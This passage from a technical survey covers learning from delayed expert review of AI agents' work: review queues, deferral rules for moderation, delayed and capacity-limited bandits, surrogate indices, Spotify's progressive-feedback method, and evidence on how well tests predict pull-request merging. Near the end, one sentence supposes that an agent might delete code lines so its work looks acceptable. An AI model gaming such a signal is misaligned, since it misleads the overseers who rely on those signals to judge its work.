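The last row is hypothetical, since no team could label every transaction immediately. The classifier in that row still found fewer fraudulent cards than the one trained only on investigators' labels. A few recent labels on suspicious cases were more useful for picking the next 100 cards than labels on every transaction. The order reverses for ranking all transactions, where the classifier trained only on investigators' labels is the worst.

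In another test, the delay for late labels rose to 15 days and the classifier used 30 days of investigators' labels instead of 15. The combined method found fraudulent cards at a rate of 38 percent in both datasets, so the extra fast labels made up for the longer wait. The combined method was also less affected by sudden changes. When the researchers joined transactions from two separate months, its share of fraudulent cards fell by 7.7 percent at the join, compared with 12.5 percent for the classifier trained on late labels.

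The researchers also tried to correct for the investigators' biased sample by giving less weight to the kinds of transaction that were most likely to be checked. This lowered the share of fraudulent cards found by the investigators' classifier from 32 percent to about 25 percent. The transactions most likely to be checked are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave less weight to the most useful examples. The algorithm in *Para-active learning* can use such weights safely because it selects cases at random with known probabilities. A system that always selects the top 100 transactions gives most of the others almost no chance of being chosen, and weighting cannot make up for labels that were never collected.

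An active learner would use some of the checks on transactions with more informative labels. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) ruled this out because investigators would not accept checking many uninteresting transactions. The 2017 paper adds that each such check would leave a high-risk transaction unexamined. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless adds active learning to the same design to supply labels to the classifier trained on investigators' feedback.

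## Limited reviewers and the queues that selection creates

The fraud investigators in the last section can check 100 cards a day, and the system never sends them more. A company that reviews agents' work may not limit how many files it sends to its reviewers. If it sends more than they can read, the files wait in a queue, and the learner's own choices add to the delay in its feedback. Most guarantees for delayed feedback assume that delays don't depend on the learner's choices, so they can't help the company decide how many files to send.

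### Backlogs and Little's law

In the running example, reviewers keep up with the 20 trajectories that the company sends each day. Suppose they can finish only 18, a 10 percent shortfall. The backlog then grows by two trajectories a day and reaches 200 after 100 working days. Clearing it at 18 a day takes about 11 days, so the company's last trajectory waits about 11 days on top of the usual ten, which more than doubles the delay.

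The two extra files a day add no evidence, because reviewers return 18 verdicts a day whether the company sends 18 files or 20. If it sent 18, the wait would stay at ten days. The company would do better to leave two trajectories a day unreviewed, provided it can pick them without biasing its comparison of the arms.

Under Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the average number of files outstanding in a stable queue equals the average number sent per day multiplied by the average number of days each one takes. If the company sends 20 files a day and each takes ten days, an average of 200 are outstanding. Similarly, the number of outstanding verdicts in each round, added up over a whole project, equals the total delay D. If reviewers can't work faster, the company can shorten the average wait only by keeping fewer files in the queue.

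Files also queue when the team has enough capacity on average, because arrivals and review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to the human review of AI output:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up, and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The formula assumes files arrive at random and treats the team as one fast reviewer. With 20 files a day and v = 1, files would wait about half a day on average if the team could finish 22 a day. The wait would be about one day if the team could finish 21, and about ten days if it could finish 20.1. A steady ten-day wait from this cause alone would mean the reviewers were busy 99.5 percent of the time. The wait in the example is more likely to come from an old backlog or the reviewers' other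 work.

### Deciding what to send for review

A company that can't have everything reviewed needs a rule for what to send to reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this choice for social platforms, where reviewers are scarce. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

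In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. The platform sees the post's type, such as text or video, but only a human reviewer can see how harmful the individual post is. The platform makes three kinds of decision:

1. It classifies the new post, which means keeping it or removing it for now.
2. It either admits the post to the review queue or lets the classification stand.
3. It schedules one waiting post for review. When the review is finished, the reviewer reverses the classification if it was wrong.

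People view a post only for a limited time, called its lifetime. A wrong classification does damage in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the lifetime ends. The nearest equivalent in agent review is a company that uses its agents' work immediately and lets experts undo it later.

Let ℓ be a post's lifetime and r the expected loss per period under the better of the two classifications. If half the posts of a type do one unit of harm per period and the other half do one unit of good, either classification is wrong for half the posts and r is 0.5. The expected loss from a post is r × ℓ without review, and at most r × d with a review that finishes after d periods. By Little's law, the platform can measure the total loss from waiting by the length of the queue.

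Relying entirely on either the model or the reviewers works badly. Suppose one post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the platform uses only the automatic classification, it loses r × ℓ on every post, while reviewing every second post without delay would halve that loss. If it sends every post to the reviewers, a post that arrives in period 200 has about 100 others ahead of it and waits about 200 periods to reach the front. Once the wait exceeds the posts' lifetime, every review comes too late. Lykouris and Weng prove that both policies can have an average regret per period of order ℓmax, the longest lifetime of any post.

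Their own rule, Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay (BACID), admits a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting

The left side is the loss that a review could avoid, scaled by a constant β. The right side estimates the congestion that one more post would add. When the queue is short, BACID admits posts even if their expected loss is small, and as the queue grows it admits only those with a large expected loss. To schedule reviews, it multiplies each type's queue length by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, and takes the oldest post from the type with the highest product.

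The choice of β balances two losses. Ignoring constants, a small β can add a loss of up to 1/β per period because too many posts go unreviewed, and a large β can add up to K × β × ℓmax because queues grow long, where K here is the number of post types. The two losses are equal when β is 1/√(Kℓmax), which gives average regret of order √(Kℓmax). With two types and a lifetime of 500 periods, this is about 32, compared with 500 for the policies that rely only on the model or only on humans. Lykouris and Weng also show that no deterministic rule can improve on order √ℓmax in general. They measure regret against a benchmark with the same review capacity but no waiting.

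A simulation tested BACID over 500,000 periods with two types of post, one borderline and one mostly harmless. On average, 0.6 posts arrived per period. Review capacity alternated between 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods and 0.1 for the next 1,000. With a lifetime of 500 and the recommended β, BACID admits a borderline post when at most five others are waiting, and a mostly harmless one when at most one other is waiting. Its average regret stayed close to zero for every lifetime from 50 to 500. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted its admissions to the true arrival rates and review capacity in each period. Their regret generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

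### Why optimism collects too few labels

BACID requires the value of r for each type. Lykouris and Weng show that the obvious way for the platform to learn these values from reviews, optimism as in UCB, can fail completely. This approach starts with a high estimate of r for unfamiliar types, which favors admitting them, and lowers the estimate as verdicts arrive.

In their example, half of the text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful. They simulated 100,000 periods in which text posts lasted 10,000 periods and videos 1,000, and reviewers finished one post every two periods on average. The text queue settles at roughly 35 posts, while at most eight videos wait at once, even under the most optimistic estimate of r. Since both types take equally long to review, BACID always schedules from the longer queue, and reviewers never see a video. Without any verdicts on videos, the platform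 estimates their average harm as zero and keeps all of the roughly 38,000 videos.

The optimistic rule counts only the loss that a review avoids on the reviewed post, which is small for a short-lived video. It leaves out that the verdict would also improve the classification of every later video. The platform learns nothing from a classification that no one reviews, whereas an ordinary bandit learner always observes the outcome of the arm it picks.

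The repaired version, Optimistic and Label-driven BACID (OLBACID), keeps a separate queue for posts whose verdicts the platform needs as labels. A new post enters this queue if two conditions hold:

- The confidence interval for its type's average harm extends clearly to both sides of zero, so the platform can't tell whether to keep or remove such posts.
- The label queue is empty.

Reviewers always take from the label queue first, but it holds only one post, so unfamiliar posts can't pile up in it. Each verdict narrows the interval, so the total number of posts that enter the label queue grows only with ln T. The average regret is again of order √(Kℓmax), apart from logarithmic factors and terms that vanish as the project gets longer.

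In the simulation, OLBACID soon identified videos as harmful and had lower regret than the optimistic rule. The advantage was largest for videos with intermediate lifetimes. Very short-lived videos do little damage when the platform misclassifies them, and long-lived ones reach reviewers even under the optimistic rule. Lykouris and Weng also give a version for large numbers of types. It describes each type by its features, as in a linear bandit, and counts waiting posts in groups with similar review times.

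Optimism about the value of review can be enough when the learner doesn't have to choose between two classifications. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can pass some of them to experts. Each answer comes with a confidence level, and the learner has to find out how accurate the answers at each level are. The best policy sends a question to the experts if the accuracy is below

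1 − M / (cost of a wrong answer)

where M is the cost of the expert's time plus the extra waiting that one more question causes. If a wrong answer costs 100 and M is 25, the policy sends questions whose answers are less than 75 percent accurate. If a longer queue raises M to 50, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

For each confidence level, the KL-PBD algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the verdicts so far. When a level has few verdicts, this low estimate makes the algorithm send more questions from that level to experts, which brings in the missing verdicts. The verdicts matter only for deciding what to send, because the learner cannot change the model's answers. For K confidence levels and T rounds, regret is at most of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the best policy for the same queue, which is a more realistic benchmark than Lykouris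 and Weng's, which assumes no waiting. In a test with 50,000 rounds of medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could finish a question every round, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower.

### A limited number of open reviews

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, limit reviews in another way. Their learner picks an arm in every round but can track at most C past rounds at once, and it sees a round's verdict only if it tracks that round continuously until the verdict arrives. Their motivating example is a website that can keep only a limited number of user sessions open while it waits to see whether visitors buy something. As in the adversarial model described earlier, outcomes and delays can follow any pattern set in advance.

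For a fixed delay, they prove that the best achievable regret is of order

√(TK(1 + d/C) + Td log K)

where K is again the number of arms. The table applies this to the running example, ignoring constants. The last column shows the largest number of verdicts that could arrive in time to affect a choice, since each slot can return about nine.

| Slots C | Order of regret | Usable verdicts, at most |
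|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,047 | 27 |
| 20 | 802 | 180 |
| 200 | 755 | 1,800 |

The algorithm for fixed delays divides the project into equal batches. In each batch, it plays one arm and tracks one round, chosen at random. With three slots, the company would use one configuration for 100 rounds, or five working days, and send one of those trajectories for review. If a batch contains b rounds, the learner in effect plays T/b rounds that each count b times, so the regret without delay is of order b × √(KT/b), or √(TKb). Batches of about d/C rounds are long enough to keep the slots from filling up, which gives the term TKd/C under the square root. This term is no larger than the delay term, Td log K, once C reaches about K/log K. More slots can then improve the rate only by a constant factor. K/log K is about three for four arms and about ten for the 36 configurations. If every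 verdict also revealed how the other arms would have done, a constant number of slots would be enough for any number of arms.

Three slots do not give the company enough information to choose well. The guarantee with three slots looks good mainly because the adversarial guarantee is already weak with all 200. With the theorem's constants, the bound for three slots is about 14,800, far more than the project's 2,000 rounds. If acceptance rates are stable, the 1,800 verdicts from 200 slots are much more useful than the 27 from three. Those 27 come to about seven per arm, fewer than the ten that proved unreliable in the first example of exploration.

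### Known delays and dropped rounds

When delays vary, a slot can collect several fast verdicts in the time it takes to collect one slow one. But always tracking the fast ones would bias the sample if slow rounds had different outcomes. Ryabchenko and colleagues avoid this with importance weighting. If the learner knows a round's delay d when it makes the choice, it tracks the round with probability proportional to C/(d + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A verdict due in 400 rounds is then about half as likely to get a slot as one due in 200, but counts about twice as much when it does. The regret has the same form as for fixed delays, with the total delay D in place of Td and an extra logarithmic factor. The guarantee requires at least order log T slots.

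If the delays are unknown, the learner can obtain a similar sample by dropping rounds. When it starts to track a round, it draws a random time limit, and it frees the slot if the verdict hasn't arrived by then. The limits come from a Pareto distribution, chosen so that the chance of waiting long enough for a delay of d is proportional to 1/(d + 1). The learner therefore drops most rounds quickly but waits long enough on a few to see very late verdicts. It needs an upper bound on the delays in advance, and its regret guarantee has an additional term that grows with that bound. Skipping a round in the earlier adversarial algorithms didn't free a slot for another verdict, because the number of open reviews was unlimited. When all delays are equal, dropping rounds doesn't improve the best achievable rate.

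A learner that doesn't know the delays and can't drop rounds has a weaker guarantee. The capacity part of its regret bound is of order (T(T + D)K/C)^(1/3). In the example with three slots, this part is about 1,020, compared with about 740 when the learner knows the fixed delay.

*Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, June 2026) extended the model to continuous settings with convex losses, where any local minimum is also the lowest overall. The learner no longer needs to know delays in advance, but it must find out when each verdict would have arrived, including those it didn't track. The number of slots needed depends on what a verdict contains. If it includes a gradient, which gives how the loss changes with each setting, order log T slots are enough to match the usual rates up to logarithmic factors.

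With bandit feedback, the learner sees only a score, and the number of slots still matters. The main term of the regret bound includes the factor 1 + σmax/C, raised to the power 1/4 for convex losses and 1/3 for strongly convex ones, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. With σmax = 200 outstanding verdicts and C = 20 slots, the factor is 11, which multiplies the main term by about 1.8 for convex losses and 2.2 for strongly convex ones. Reviewers sometimes say that an agent should have taken fewer steps, which gives a direction for improvement, but an accept-or-reject verdict gives no gradient.

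### How well the models fit expert review

The capacity model assumes that an unfinished review occupies a slot for the whole delay. This fits an open user session or a patient whom a clinical trial must monitor until the outcome is known, but a file waiting in an expert's queue takes up none of the expert's time. If each file takes an hour to read, 20 files a day occupy two and a half full-time reviewers. By Little's law, reviewers are reading only two or three files at any moment during working hours, while about 200 are outstanding. Setting C equal to three for this team would allow at most 27 usable verdicts in the whole project, even though the reviewers return 20 every day. The model would fit better if each pending review tied up something else, such as a test environment that must keep running until the expert inspects it.

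A limit on open files also has a different effect when the delay comes from a queue. Ryabchenko and colleagues set the delays in advance, so a limit of 60 open files and a delay of 200 rounds would lose about 70 percent of the verdicts. But if the ten-day wait comes entirely from the company's own backlog, the company could shorten it by withholding 140 files, seven days' work, from review once. The backlog would fall from 200 files to 60, and later verdicts would arrive after three days instead of ten, still at 20 a day.

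Lykouris and Weng's model describes this effect correctly, because a waiting post uses no reviewer time and each admission delays others. The platform doesn't choose which posts arrive, however, while the company chooses the configuration that produces each trajectory. BACID also requires a known lifetime and a constant loss per period, which would be hard to specify if the company doesn't use an agent's work until an expert accepts it. Neither model covers a learner whose choices among arms also lengthen the queue.

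Lykouris and Weng assume that experts are always right, as do Saketos and colleagues. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If their disagreements came from independent errors at the same rate for every kind of work, each grader would be wrong about 18 percent of the time. A bandit learner could still rank the arms correctly, but the observed gaps between arms would shrink by about a third. Separating two arms would then take about 2.4 times as many verdicts, which would lengthen the queue.

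Reviewers' errors do more damage in the moderation model, where a human verdict replaces the automatic one. In the earlier example, a platform that removed every video would be wrong 5 percent of the time. Reviewers who are wrong 18 percent of the time would make those decisions worse, yet BACID would still count each review as avoiding a loss. Lykouris and Weng leave scheduling with imperfect reviewers as an open question.

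Missed errors can also create more work for the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that longer reviews catch more errors, with diminishing returns, and that some missed errors come back for correction. Suppose a team has 22 hours of reviewing time a day and receives 20 files a day that take an hour each. If a fifth of the files later return for another hour's work, the daily demand is 24 hours, and the queue grows without limit. In their model, a reviewer trying to save time overall should respond to congestion by checking only riskier work and spending less time on each check. This result is theoretical, but if real reviewers behave this way, a company that overfills the queue will receive later and less accurate verdicts.

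## Learning from early signals before the verdict

An early signal is an observation that helps predict an expert's verdict on a trajectory before the verdict arrives. If the agent writes code, for example, automated tests can finish within minutes of the run, while the verdict takes ten working days. Other early signals include the milestones an agent reaches during a long task, the size of its changes and an automated judge's score.

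The company can ignore these signals and wait for the verdicts. It can treat a signal as the goal, for example by choosing the arm that passes the most tests. Or it can learn how the signals predict verdicts and choose the arm with the best predicted verdict.

Waiting for verdicts does fairly little harm in the running example. If acceptance rates are stable, the company loses about 30 acceptances by going without verdicts for the first ten days. It would lose 200 if it used arm 2 throughout because that arm passed the most tests. Early signals are more valuable when the delay takes up a large part of the project, or when new arms keep replacing old ones before the old ones' verdicts arrive.

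### Surrogates and the surrogate index

A signal can stand in for the verdict if it meets a criterion that the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. In expert review, the criterion requires that once the company knows the task and the signal, knowing which arm produced the trajectory does not improve its prediction of the verdict:

P(accept | signal, task, arm) = P(accept | signal, task)

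A signal that meets this condition is a surrogate. A test result is unlikely to be one alone, because experts also look for things that tests don't measure. Susan Athey and others therefore combine many early signals into a surrogate index. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, the assumption becomes easier to defend as the index includes more signals, since together they can carry more of the arm's effect. The method has three steps:

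1. Use past records to estimate the average verdict for each combination of signals and task features.
2. Look up this average for every new trajectory as soon as its signals are in.
3. Average the results for each arm.

For example, experts may have accepted 80 percent of past trajectories that passed the tests and 30 percent of those that failed. If a new arm passes the tests in 90 of 100 runs, its index is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the company has this estimate on the day the runs finish.

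*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The first is that the arms receive comparable tasks, which the company can ensure by assigning tasks at random. The second is that the link between signals and verdicts is the same in the old records and the new project. The second assumption would fail if reviewers had become stricter since the old records were made.

### A good predictor that ranks the arms wrongly

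A signal can predict individual verdicts well and still make the wrong arm look better. The table shows 100 trajectories from each of arms 1 and 2, with the same acceptance rates as before.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 80 | 90 |
| Accepted after passing | 64 (80%) | 58 (64%) |
| Fail the tests | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted after failing | 6 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| Accepted in total | 70 | 60 |

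Within each arm, experts are about three times as likely to accept a trajectory that passes the tests as one that fails. But arm 2 passes more often than arm 1 and is accepted less often. Like the pass rate, a surrogate index fitted to all 200 records wrongly ranks arm 2 higher, with estimated acceptance rates of 63 percent for arm 1 and 67 percent for arm 2. Experts may be rejecting arm 2's code because it is hard to maintain, which the tests don't measure. More trajectories would not correct the estimates, but a signal that measured maintainability might.

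The company could check Prentice's criterion by comparing how often experts accept passing work from each arm. By a standard sample-size formula, it would need about 125 reviewed passes per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between acceptance rates of 80 and 64 percent, and about 290 for the difference between 80 and 70 percent. Telling arm 1 from arm 2 directly takes about 350 verdicts per arm, so the company saves little if it has to test the surrogate on the same arms it wants to compare. It can save more verdicts by using records on earlier arms, provided the new arms behave similarly.

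Hidden differences between tasks can also bias the index. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and experts accept 90 percent of the work on easy tasks and 30 percent of the work on hard ones, regardless of the test results. Agents pass the tests on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones. In the combined records, experts accept 69 percent of the work that passes and 40 percent of the work that fails, but only because more of the passing work comes from easy tasks. A new configuration that also passes the tests on 90 percent of hard tasks would raise the index by almost six points without gaining any acceptances.

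When a task's difficulty affects both the early signal and the final outcome, a surrogate index that omits difficulty overstates the benefit of improving the signal. Recording each task's difficulty removes this error. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the signal but makes the outcome worse, as when a website increases short-term engagement but loses users in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* proposes a method for cases where such a common cause is unobserved.

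### Learning what each state means

A bandit learner can also estimate the link between signals and verdicts during the project. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) study a learner that picks an arm, immediately observes one of S possible states and receives the reward d rounds later. The arm affects the reward only through the state, so the state is a surrogate in Prentice's sense. Their example is a service that recommends books. A sudden change in a book's popularity changes how often people download it, but in the model the chance that they read a downloaded book stays the same.

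The NSD-UCRL2 algorithm uses a window of recent rounds to estimate how often each arm leads to each state, since those frequencies can change but the learner sees the states without delay. It uses every reward received so far to estimate the average reward in each state, since those averages don't change. It then plays the arm with the highest expected reward consistent with both sets of estimates, as UCB does with a single average.

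This helps when the arms change repeatedly. Suppose a supplier updates the agents' model every 20 working days, which divides the company's project into five periods. A learner that relied only on verdicts would have no relevant ones for the first ten days of each period, or 1,000 rounds in total. With NSD-UCRL2, the delay adds only one term to the regret bound, of order S × d, which is 400 for a pass-or-fail signal. The bound's other terms don't grow with the delay. Vernade and colleagues note that there must be more changes than states for the method to handle delay better than one that ignores the signal.

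In simulations with four arms, three states, three changes and 8,000 rounds, NSD-UCRL2 had lower regret than UCB and sliding-window UCB. With long delays, it also did better than a UCB rule that was given the times of the changes but did not use the states.

Another experiment with two arms tested what happens when the state doesn't carry the arm's whole effect. In some rounds, the state was random and the reward depended directly on the arm. When these made up 10 percent of rounds, the arm that looked better from the states was still better, with an average reward of 0.64 against 0.47, and NSD-UCRL2 did as well as UCB. At 30 percent, the averages became 0.52 and 0.56, so the other arm was better. UCB found it, while the regret of NSD-UCRL2 kept growing.

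### When intermediate states reduce the cost of delay

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, asked how much such states can help if parts of the problem change arbitrarily. The answer depends on the link from states to outcomes. If an adversary can change that link, regret is of order √((K + d)T), the same as for a learner that sees no states at all. A test result does not help the company predict today's verdicts if reviewers may treat passing work differently every day. If each state has a fixed average outcome, the rate becomes

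√((K + min(S, d))T)

apart from logarithmic factors, even if the frequency of each state changes arbitrarily. The number of states replaces the delay whenever it is smaller.

The company might sort test results into five states, from no tests passed to all tests passed. With K = 4, d = 200 and T = 2,000, the rate is √(9 × 2,000), or about 134, if the link is stable, and √(204 × 2,000), or about 639, if it is not.

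But the company could not achieve a rate of 134 in a project this short, because the learner first has to find out what each state means and no verdict arrives for 200 rounds. Esposito and colleagues prove that this adds a term of order (d + 1)√S when the states' frequencies can change arbitrarily and the project is long enough. For the company, this term is about 449, so a fairer comparison is 449 against 639. The term doesn't grow with T, but the simple rate describes the regret only when T is well above d². Here d² is 40,000 rounds, or 2,000 working days.

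Their algorithm, MetaBIO, has this drawback because it must learn each state's average loss from real verdicts. It runs an ordinary algorithm for delayed bandits and counts the verdicts received for each state. If the current state has at least as many verdicts as are now outstanding, MetaBIO immediately gives the ordinary algorithm a slightly optimistic estimate of that state's average loss. Otherwise it waits for the real verdict. With S states, it has to wait in at most 2Sσmax rounds. For the company, that limit is 2 × 5 × 200 = 2,000 rounds, the whole project, so the analysis does not guarantee any benefit. Old records of states and their verdicts would shorten the learning period if the link between them had stayed the same.

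In simulations with three states, 10,000 rounds and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same ordinary algorithm run without the states. With a delay of 100 rounds, its advantage shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12. With 14 states and a delay of 4 rounds, it did worse than the algorithm that ignored the states. A second version, MetaAdaBIO, avoids this by using the states only after the total delay has become large compared with the number of states times the number of rounds.

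Making the signal too detailed is therefore a mistake. Ten pass-or-fail tests have 1,024 possible combinations of results, far more than the delay of 200 rounds. Counting how many tests passed gives only 11 states, but loses information if some tests matter more than others.

### Updating on part of an outcome

A long task may produce a series of signals, each more informative than the last. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed for this case at the audio service Spotify. The arms are podcast shows, and the reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Spotify learns the total only after 60 days but sees each day's activity as it happens.

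Their algorithm treats the whole sequence as the outcome. Each show has an unknown average for every one of the 60 days, and the algorithm models those averages as jointly normal. A covariance matrix describes how strongly the days are related across shows, and a second matrix describes how individual listeners vary around a show's averages. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Before the project, it estimates the average sequence and both matrices from earlier shows with complete records.
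2. Each day, it adds the newly revealed part of every listener's sequence and updates its beliefs about all 60 averages, including those for days nobody has reached yet.
3. To choose a show, it draws a complete set of averages for each show from its current beliefs, calculates the total reward for each draw and picks the highest.

The update uses the same formula as the Gaussian process described earlier, with days in place of options. Suppose each agent configuration has an average early score and an average final score. Across configurations, each average has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The early score on a single trajectory has a noise variance of 4. The table shows the learner's posterior for the final average after the early scores average one point above expectation.

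| Early scores seen | Expected final average, above prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Early scores alone cannot remove all of the learner's uncertainty about an arm's average final score, because an arm's average early score and average final score are not perfectly correlated. Thompson sampling uses this remaining uncertainty to keep trying other arms. If the learner treated the early score as the reward, its uncertainty would keep shrinking and it might settle on the wrong arm.

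In *Impatient Bandits*, an earlier paper on the same method, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) argue that the normal model can be used even though daily listening is recorded as yes or no, because the algorithm only needs to estimate each show's averages, and averages over many listeners are close to normal. The argument is weaker for a configuration with 20 trajectories than for a show with thousands of listeners.

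### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang and colleagues call the information in the incomplete sequences the value of progressive feedback (VoPF). Formally, it is the mutual information between an arm's true average reward and the early observations, beyond what the complete outcomes already reveal. In the normal model,

VoPF = ½ ln(variance without early signals / variance with them)

They prove that Thompson sampling's expected regret in any round of choices is at most

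exp(−VoPF) × the bound for a learner that waits for complete outcomes

plus a small rounding error. The factor exp(−VoPF) is the ratio of the two standard deviations. In the example, the early signals reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 before any verdict arrives. VoPF is then about 0.51 and the factor is 0.6, so the bound falls by 40 percent.

If the learner knows the early average exactly and its correlation with the final average is ρ, the bound is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²) before any verdicts arrive. A moderate correlation of 0.5 lowers the bound by only 13 percent, while 0.95 lowers it by 69 percent. The advantage shrinks once complete outcomes start to arrive. In simulations with 20 arms and sequences of 25 observations, the measured benefit closely followed the predicted benefit, which dropped sharply when the first sequences were complete.

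The relevant correlation is across arms, between each arm's average early signal and its average final outcome. In the earlier table, passing the tests predicts acceptance within each arm, but the arm with the higher pass rate has the lower acceptance rate. A company can estimate VoPF from past records before relying on a signal, but it needs records on many arms. If it observed a correlation of 0.8 across four past arms, a standard 95 percent interval for the true value would run from about −0.7 to 0.996. With 200 arms, the interval would be about 0.74 to 0.85.

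### Results from Spotify

Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 200 shows, then tested the algorithm on the listening records of 200 later ones. They compared it with Thompson sampling on complete 60-day outcomes and with a version that tried to maximize a short-term proxy, whether the listener came back the day after discovering the show.

The day-two proxy was the only method whose regret did not level off, because the shows that bring listeners back the next day are not always those they keep playing for two months. The method that waited for complete outcomes did about as badly as the proxy for the first 60 days and improved only when those outcomes arrived. The algorithm that used partial sequences had much lower regret over that period, only slightly higher than that of an imaginary learner that saw all 60 days immediately.

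Most of this advantage came from the old records. When the researchers replaced the fitted model with one that treated the days as unrelated, the algorithm did about as badly as the method that waited, because it could not use listening on day 3 to predict listening on day 50.

In another simulation, a new show replaced one of the 60 available shows each day, so a show left soon after its first complete outcomes arrived. The method that waited for complete outcomes did no better than the day-two proxy over 340 days. The algorithm that used partial sequences had less than half the regret of either. A company that replaced its configurations every few weeks would have a similar problem with a ten-day delay.

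Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw a row of recommended podcasts they had not played before. In the control group, the system estimated long-term listening only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows a default value. In the treatment group, it also used the incomplete sequences. The table shows the change per impression (each time a recommendation appeared on a user's screen).

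| Measure per impression | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% higher | Slightly lower |
| Days active within 60 days | Over 50% higher | 7% higher |
| Minutes played within 60 days | Over 50% higher | Over 10% higher |
| Return days within 60 days | Over 50% higher | Over 10% higher |

The number of impressions hardly changed, so the gains came from choosing better shows rather than from showing more of them. But the system did not deliberately explore. It ranked shows by their expected value instead of sampling from its posterior distribution, so the test supports the prediction model but not its combination with Thompson sampling. The control was also weak for new shows, since it had no estimate of their long-term appeal.

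### Partial feedback for finding the best arm

Early signals can also help with best-arm identification. In *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback*, Grover, Markov and colleagues (2018) showed that partial feedback can offset the additional samples that delay would otherwise require. Their algorithms work whether the partial feedback is a biased or an unbiased estimate of the final result. In experiments on fast charging for batteries and on planning wildlife corridors, they significantly outperformed methods that did not use partial feedback.

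Their model treats the partial observations as independent noisy readings of the final result. This assumption would suit quick assessments of the same trajectory by several people, but it suits milestones less well, because an agent that gets stuck at the second milestone usually misses the third too. The Spotify model allows for this dependence between observations.

### How well tests predict acceptance

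The best evidence on early signals from agents comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge each one, and their decision is the closest public equivalent of an expert's verdict.

Passing tests is a weak sign that experts will accept the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined AI agents' solutions that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Unlike human developers,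 the tested agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Even with this finding, tests would probably still rank agents correctly if maintainers accepted the same share of passing work from every agent. But according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, the share of passing work that maintainers would reject ranged from half to two thirds, depending on the model. If that range is more than noise, test results do not meet Prentice's criterion. For example, a model that passes 60 percent of the time and has half of its passing work accepted would produce 30 acceptable changes per 100 tasks, while one that passes 75 percent of the time and has a third accepted would produce only 25.

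Failing tests may be more informative than passing ones. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempts by agents to fix bugs and found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were frequent reasons for not merging them, along with workflow and timing problems. A company could therefore treat a failed test as an early sign of rejection and give almost no weight to a pass.

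Whether an agent adds its own tests is a weak predictor of whether its pull request will be merged. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found similar merge rates for pull requests with and without them. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that neither added tests nor the number of revisions was significantly associated with merging after accounting for reviewers' engagement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' attempts to make software faster, suggests one reason. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the original code, so they could not show that the fix worked.

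The size and type of change may be better signals. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, even after accounting for the agent and the reviewers' engagement. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the share of deleted lines was the only property of the fix itself that predicted merging consistently within agents and within projects. Both signals are available as soon as the agent finishes. But these are associations, and deletions might stop predicting merging if an agent deleted lines to look acceptable.

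Records of human work can be a poor basis for predicting verdicts on agents' work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7 percent higher odds of merging for people's pull requests and 2.8 percent lower odds for agents'. Over ten comments, the odds would be about 31 percent higher for people and 25 percent lower for agents. A surrogate index fitted to people's pull requests would therefore raise an agent's predicted odds of merging with each comment, when it should lower them.

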